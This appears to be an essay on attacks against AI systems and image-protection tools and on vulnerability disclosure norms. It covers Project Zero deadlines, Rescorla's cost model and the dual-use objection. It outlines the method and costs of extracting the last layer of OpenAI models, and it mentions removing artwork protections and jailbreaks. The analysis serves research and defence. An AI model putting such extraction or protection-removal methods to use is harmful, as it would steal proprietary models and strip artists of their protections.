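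By early 2026, copiers hardly needed a specialized attack. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) removed six kinds of protection with ordinary image models and a plain text instruction. One test used 19 Van Gogh paintings protected with Mist. An automatic classifier put Van Gogh among its top three guesses for 1.3% of the images from a model trained on the protected paintings, and for 74.6% of those from a model trained on the cleaned versions. Pleimling and colleagues did not test Glaze, and their study with human raters had only 21 participants. But those raters found that LightShed did poorly against Mist, so its near-perfect detection of Nightshade evidently doesn't carry over to every tool.

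They also tried to build protections that took their attack into account. When they did this for a tool meant to protect photographs of faces from manipulation, the attack still removed the protection from 83% of the pictures. This counts against the Glaze team's hope of keeping up with attacks through updates, though the sample was only 17 pictures.

Artists can still download Glaze. Its home page offers version 2.2 for Windows, with support for newer graphics cards. But the last update the page describes as a response to an attack is version 2.1.

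Kang, Park and colleagues addressed the complaint that artists cannot tell how vulnerable they are in *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?* (November 2026). They applied six protection methods, not including Glaze, to 300 artworks. They counted an artwork as protected if about half of the imitations lost its style or were too distorted to use. After noisy upscaling, only about half of the artworks met that standard, even at the strongest setting.

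Their software predicts the outcome for each picture before the artist posts it, using roughly a quarter of the computation needed to train a model to copy it. By one measure of style, 33% of the artworks it warned about met the standard after noisy upscaling, compared with 74% of the others. About one in four pictures that get no warning therefore still fall short.

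## Disclosure rules from software security and the dual-use objection

Hönig and colleagues told the makers of Glaze about their attack before publishing it. This custom comes from software security, where people who found flaws argued for about twenty years over whom to tell and when. Carlini comes from the same field and still leans toward its rules, though he doubts they fit every attack on a machine learning system.

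### Full disclosure or silence

In the 1990s, someone who found a security flaw in a program could report it only to the company that sold the program, or publish the details right away, which is called full disclosure. In October 2001 Scott Culp, who ran Microsoft's security response center, called full disclosure "information anarchy" and said that researchers should stop arming hackers. In *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2001) accused Microsoft of leading a campaign to restrict information about flaws.

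In January 2007 Schneier argued in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* that software companies needed public pressure to fix security flaws. A flaw hurts a program's users far more than its seller, so the seller has little reason to fix it until it becomes embarrassing. Companies ignored researchers who reported flaws privately, and sometimes threatened to sue them. If researchers announced a flaw but withheld the details, companies called it "theoretical". By Schneier's account, companies began to fix flaws only when researchers published the full details. He was willing to give companies advance notice, but thought it worked only because they knew publication would follow.

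Marcus Ranum (2007) argued against disclosure in *The Vulnerability Disclosure Game*. He had opposed it since the mid-1990s, and after ten years of it he thought people were still finding flaws at about the same rate. By his account, companies were spending more on security, finders were selling attacks to the highest bidder, and consultants were getting on television. Much of his column is about motives, like the complaints against Carlini, and it has the same weakness, because a finder who wants fame may still make software safer. The constant rate is a better argument, but Ranum gave it only as his impression.

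Eric Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, had already tried to measure it. In his model, if a researcher reports a flaw, the company releases a fix and the world learns of the flaw at the same moment. Attackers then break into machines whose owners have not installed the fix, at a cost C_pub. If the researcher keeps quiet, there is no harm unless an attacker finds the same flaw, which has probability p. That adds a period of secret attacks, at a cost C_priv, before the public ones. Reporting therefore lowers the expected cost only if

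p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

If secret attacks do a quarter as much damage as public ones, p has to be above 0.8. To estimate p, Rescorla used a public database of flaws up to 2003. If researchers were using up the supply of flaws, they should have found fewer in a program as it aged, but he saw at most a weak decline. On the reading most favorable to disclosure, half of a program's flaws would be found in about two and a half years. He could not rule out that the supply was staying constant, in which case p would be close to zero.

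This is a more serious challenge than Ranum's because it applies even to a researcher who tells only the company. But Rescorla assumed that people find flaws in random order. If they all search in the same places, rediscovery is more likely than that assumption implies. He also left out how embarrassment affects companies, since he knew of no good data on it. He limited his conclusion to new examples of known kinds of flaw, and said that research into new kinds may well be worthwhile. Carlini's attacks include both. His 2018 work on obfuscated gradients described a general way for defenses to fail, while he says that the third break of Sabre taught nothing new.

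In a reply to Ranum, the hacker Weld Pond granted that silence about flaws would mean fewer attacks by "script kiddies", who run tools that other people wrote. But he thought the remaining attackers would be far worse, because they could find or buy flaws and expect each one to stay useful for months.

The field settled on coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maker first and publishes after a fix or a set deadline. Schneier, in *The Vulnerabilities Market and the Future of Security*, thinks the compromise lasted because researchers known to be responsible could get consulting work.

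### How a deadline works

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has the best-known deadline. Under its *90+30 policy*, a company has 90 days to release a fix, and the team publishes the details 30 days after the fix comes out. If the company fixes the flaw on day 47, the team publishes the details on day 77. If there is no fix by day 90, the team publishes that day, unless the company can promise one within another 14 days. The deadline drops to 7 days when attackers are already using the flaw.

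In 2021, the team introduced the 30-day period for users to install a fix. Willis (2021) wrote that the team still thought its publications did more good than harm, but had listened to people who worried about opportunistic attacks.

The team's earlier experience supports Schneier. Project Zero (2019), in an FAQ last updated in July 2025, says its researchers had spent over a decade letting companies choose the date. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came. Between February 2015 and July 2025, companies fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 in the grace period, or 96.9% in all. The team is judging its own policy here, and companies had other reasons to get faster. The figures also measure how quickly companies fix flaws, not whether finding flaws leaves fewer of them, which was Rescorla's question.

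The team argues that the flaws it publishes without a fix help attackers very little, because a report usually covers one link in a longer chain, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest could find a different flaw to use. It adds that it publishes very few flaws without a fix.

Spectre and Meltdown were an exception. These processor design flaws let a program read other programs' data, including passwords. Horn, who was on the Project Zero team, reported them to Intel, AMD and ARM on June 1, 2017 (Horn, 2018), and Project Zero lists the extended deadline as 216 days, which ended on January 3, 2018. In the Metacast transcript, Carlini misremembered the time the companies got to respond as a year. Project Zero counts ten extensions in 2,103 cases.

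Carlini also justified the long wait by saying there was good evidence that attackers would not find the flaws for a very long time. But according to *Meltdown and Spectre*, the website about the two flaws, three teams discovered Meltdown independently and two people discovered Spectre. All of them reported what they found. If three honest teams could find the same flaw, a dishonest one could have too, and according to the site, such attacks leave no traces in ordinary logs. The independent discoveries and the lack of traces make it hard to believe that p was close to zero.

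Since July 2025, the team has also been announcing its reports of flaws within about a week of making them, without giving the details. Willis (2025) explains that a fix often goes first to another company, which has to build it into its own product before any user is safer. By November 3, Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2025), the running list of these reports, showed 57 cases from 2026 as closed, all within 101 days. Six more were past their deadline without a fix, five of them in Google's own Android and Pixel products.

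### A flaw that OpenAI could fix

Some attacks on machine learning systems fit this scheme well. Carlini's example is the one that recovered the last layer of OpenAI's models, which Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, describe in full. The last layer multiplies a hidden list of h numbers by a matrix W to get one score for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next:

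scores = W × hidden list.

A typical open model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens but an h of only a few thousand, so the scores cannot all vary independently. OpenAI had not published h, which is the width of the model, or W, but an attacker with enough scores can compute h and then recover W up to a change of coordinates.

| Model | h | Cost of finding h | Cost of recovering W |
|---|---|---|---|
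| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The team got OpenAI's permission before taking any weights and deleted the data afterwards. It told every service it knew to be vulnerable, and several that were not vulnerable, and published once the affected companies had protections in place. At OpenAI's request, it left out the width of the two newer models. A company could make the attack ten times as expensive by preventing customers from combining two particular settings, and could still offer each setting separately.

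Carlini and colleagues defend publication by saying that the flaw exists whether or not they report it, and that malicious people are likely to find an attack this simple. Another group discovered the same flaw at about the same time, which is some evidence that others would find it. The case was also easy because the team saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer and no obvious way to extract the next one. Neither waiting nor publishing risked much harm, so a researcher can publish a flaw like this late and in nearly full detail.

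### Flaws that 90 days will not fix

Carlini does not think the same procedure makes sense for adversarial examples. He said in the Metacast interview that researchers have been trying to fix them for ten years, and "another 90 days is not going to help you at all." He might warn a company out of courtesy so that it could add a filter against that attack, but the underlying weakness would remain.

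Biologists have offered Carlini a more worrying comparison. If somebody worked out how to make a new pathogen, giving notice before publishing the method would not help, because nobody could fix the problem in that time. Carlini did not know whether attacks on AI were more like that or more like software flaws. He leaned toward software, and admitted that this was because that was his background. In January 2025 he expected the field to have established norms in "a year or two".

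Nearly two years later, machine learning has better forms for reporting flaws, but no norm comparable to software security's 90-day deadline. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. Some people simply posted their jailbreaks on social media. Longpre and colleagues had complained about the disorder in 2025, and in June 2026 they still called the system fragmented.

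They propose a single form that can send one report to several developers and databases at once. This would help most with an attack that works on many companies' models, since whoever finds one now has to contact each company separately. But the form doesn't settle how long to wait before publishing. Sharing reports widely also has risks. Project Zero usually refuses to pass its reports to third parties because it has seen such sharing lead to leaks and slower fixes.

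### The dual-use objection

Even if the forms worked perfectly and every company answered them, some people would still object to publication because knowledge of an attack is dual-use, meaning it helps both those who protect a system and those who would abuse it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) give the most careful version of this objection in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, written after OpenAI had delayed releasing its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. They doubted that OpenAI and its critics were right to borrow their arguments from software security.

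They ask whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, and whether they can use it. Publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to apply an attack but not to discover it. It helps defenders only if they did not already know about the problem, a good fix exists, and the fix can reach everyone who needs it.

Software does well on all of these. People often find the same flaws independently, programmers can usually write a fix within weeks, and an automatic update delivers it. Physical locks do badly. In 2003, for instance, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete fix was to give up master keys. Shevlane and Dafoe think AI will often resemble the lock, because it exploits habits that people can't easily change. For example, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone,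 and no update will stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in software security.

Most of their examples involve AI used as a weapon against something else. Carlini attacks the AI system itself, and the company that runs it can often respond centrally, as OpenAI did. Their conclusion therefore does not transfer directly to his work, though their questions still apply. The answers are fairly favorable to publishing a jailbreak when a company hosts the model, because the company can at least add a filter overnight. If people have downloaded the model and run it themselves, the company cannot add a filter to their copies. The artists who used Glaze were in a similar position with the pictures they had already posted.

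Shevlane and Dafoe's framework can also be used to answer Weld Pond, because they say it is wrong to consider only the most capable attackers, who may need no help, when there are many less capable ones. Who is right depends on the flaw. If a weakness takes rare skill to find, keeping quiet about it mostly protects against ordinary criminals but leaves everyone exposed to the few who do find it. Keeping quiet protects hardly anyone when any competent person could put the attack together in an afternoon.

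Researchers sometimes defend publishing by saying that another team would have published the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this excuse because everyone could use it, and they tell researchers to ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow. Their answer seems right. But when two teams find a flaw at the same time, as happened with the stolen layer, that is also evidence that attackers could find it, and Shevlane and Dafoe's framework does include such evidence.

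They leave out the other benefits of open science, and they don't treat publication as all or nothing. A researcher can release the basic result, the details, the code or a finished tool, and each is useful to different people. Reporting that a defense fails is enough to warn anyone who relies on it. The code mostly helps people who could not have written it, including other researchers who want to test their own defenses. So when an attack has no fix and could lead to grave harm, a researcher can publish the failure, give the method privately to the maker and withhold the tool. The drawback is that outsiders then have to trust a claim they can't check, and the literature on broken defenses shows that such claims are often wrong.

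### Disclosure in 2026

Anthropic made a similar choice about an entire model in April, when it restricted Claude Mythos to security researchers through a program called Project Glasswing (Willison, 2026). Willison thought the restriction sounded necessary. Like a disclosure deadline, it gives defenders a head start, although Anthropic held back a tool for finding flaws rather than a description of a flaw. The head start lasts only until somebody else has a comparable model. This example suggests that a safety researcher who has built a powerful automated attack should share it with defenders first and use the time to get flaws fixed. It is a poor reason to withhold the results, since attackers may be building the same tool.

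Willison wrote on June 15 that a jailbreak had triggered a response from the US government, and that Anthropic called the flaw "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". He also quoted a source familiar with the administration's thinking who suggested that the remedy might be an "attitude fix", so the government may have been responding to more than the technical flaw.

If a narrow jailbreak can prompt a government to act, researchers need to state exactly which questions an attack worked on, how often it worked, and whether it carries over to others. Reporting the attack privately to the maker and delaying publication leaves time to establish this. Schneier would expect the threat of government action to make companies fix flaws faster, but it might equally make them less willing to invite attacks or to admit that one had worked.

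Tools like Claude Mythos could also strain the deadline if they find flaws faster than people can fix them. Project Zero defends publishing unfixed flaws partly by pointing out how few there are. That defense would weaken if thousands of deadlines expired before the software's maintainers, who are sometimes volunteers, got to the reports. Keeping quiet for longer would be no safer, because anyone with a similar model could find the same flaws, which would raise Rescorla's p.

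Researchers who face such a backlog could stagger their reports, starting with the most dangerous flaws, and send a proposed fix with each one, as Project Zero often does. A longer deadline is reasonable when a maintainer is clearly working through a backlog. An attack on a model's basic robustness may have no fix, in which case a longer deadline would only postpone the decision about what to publish.
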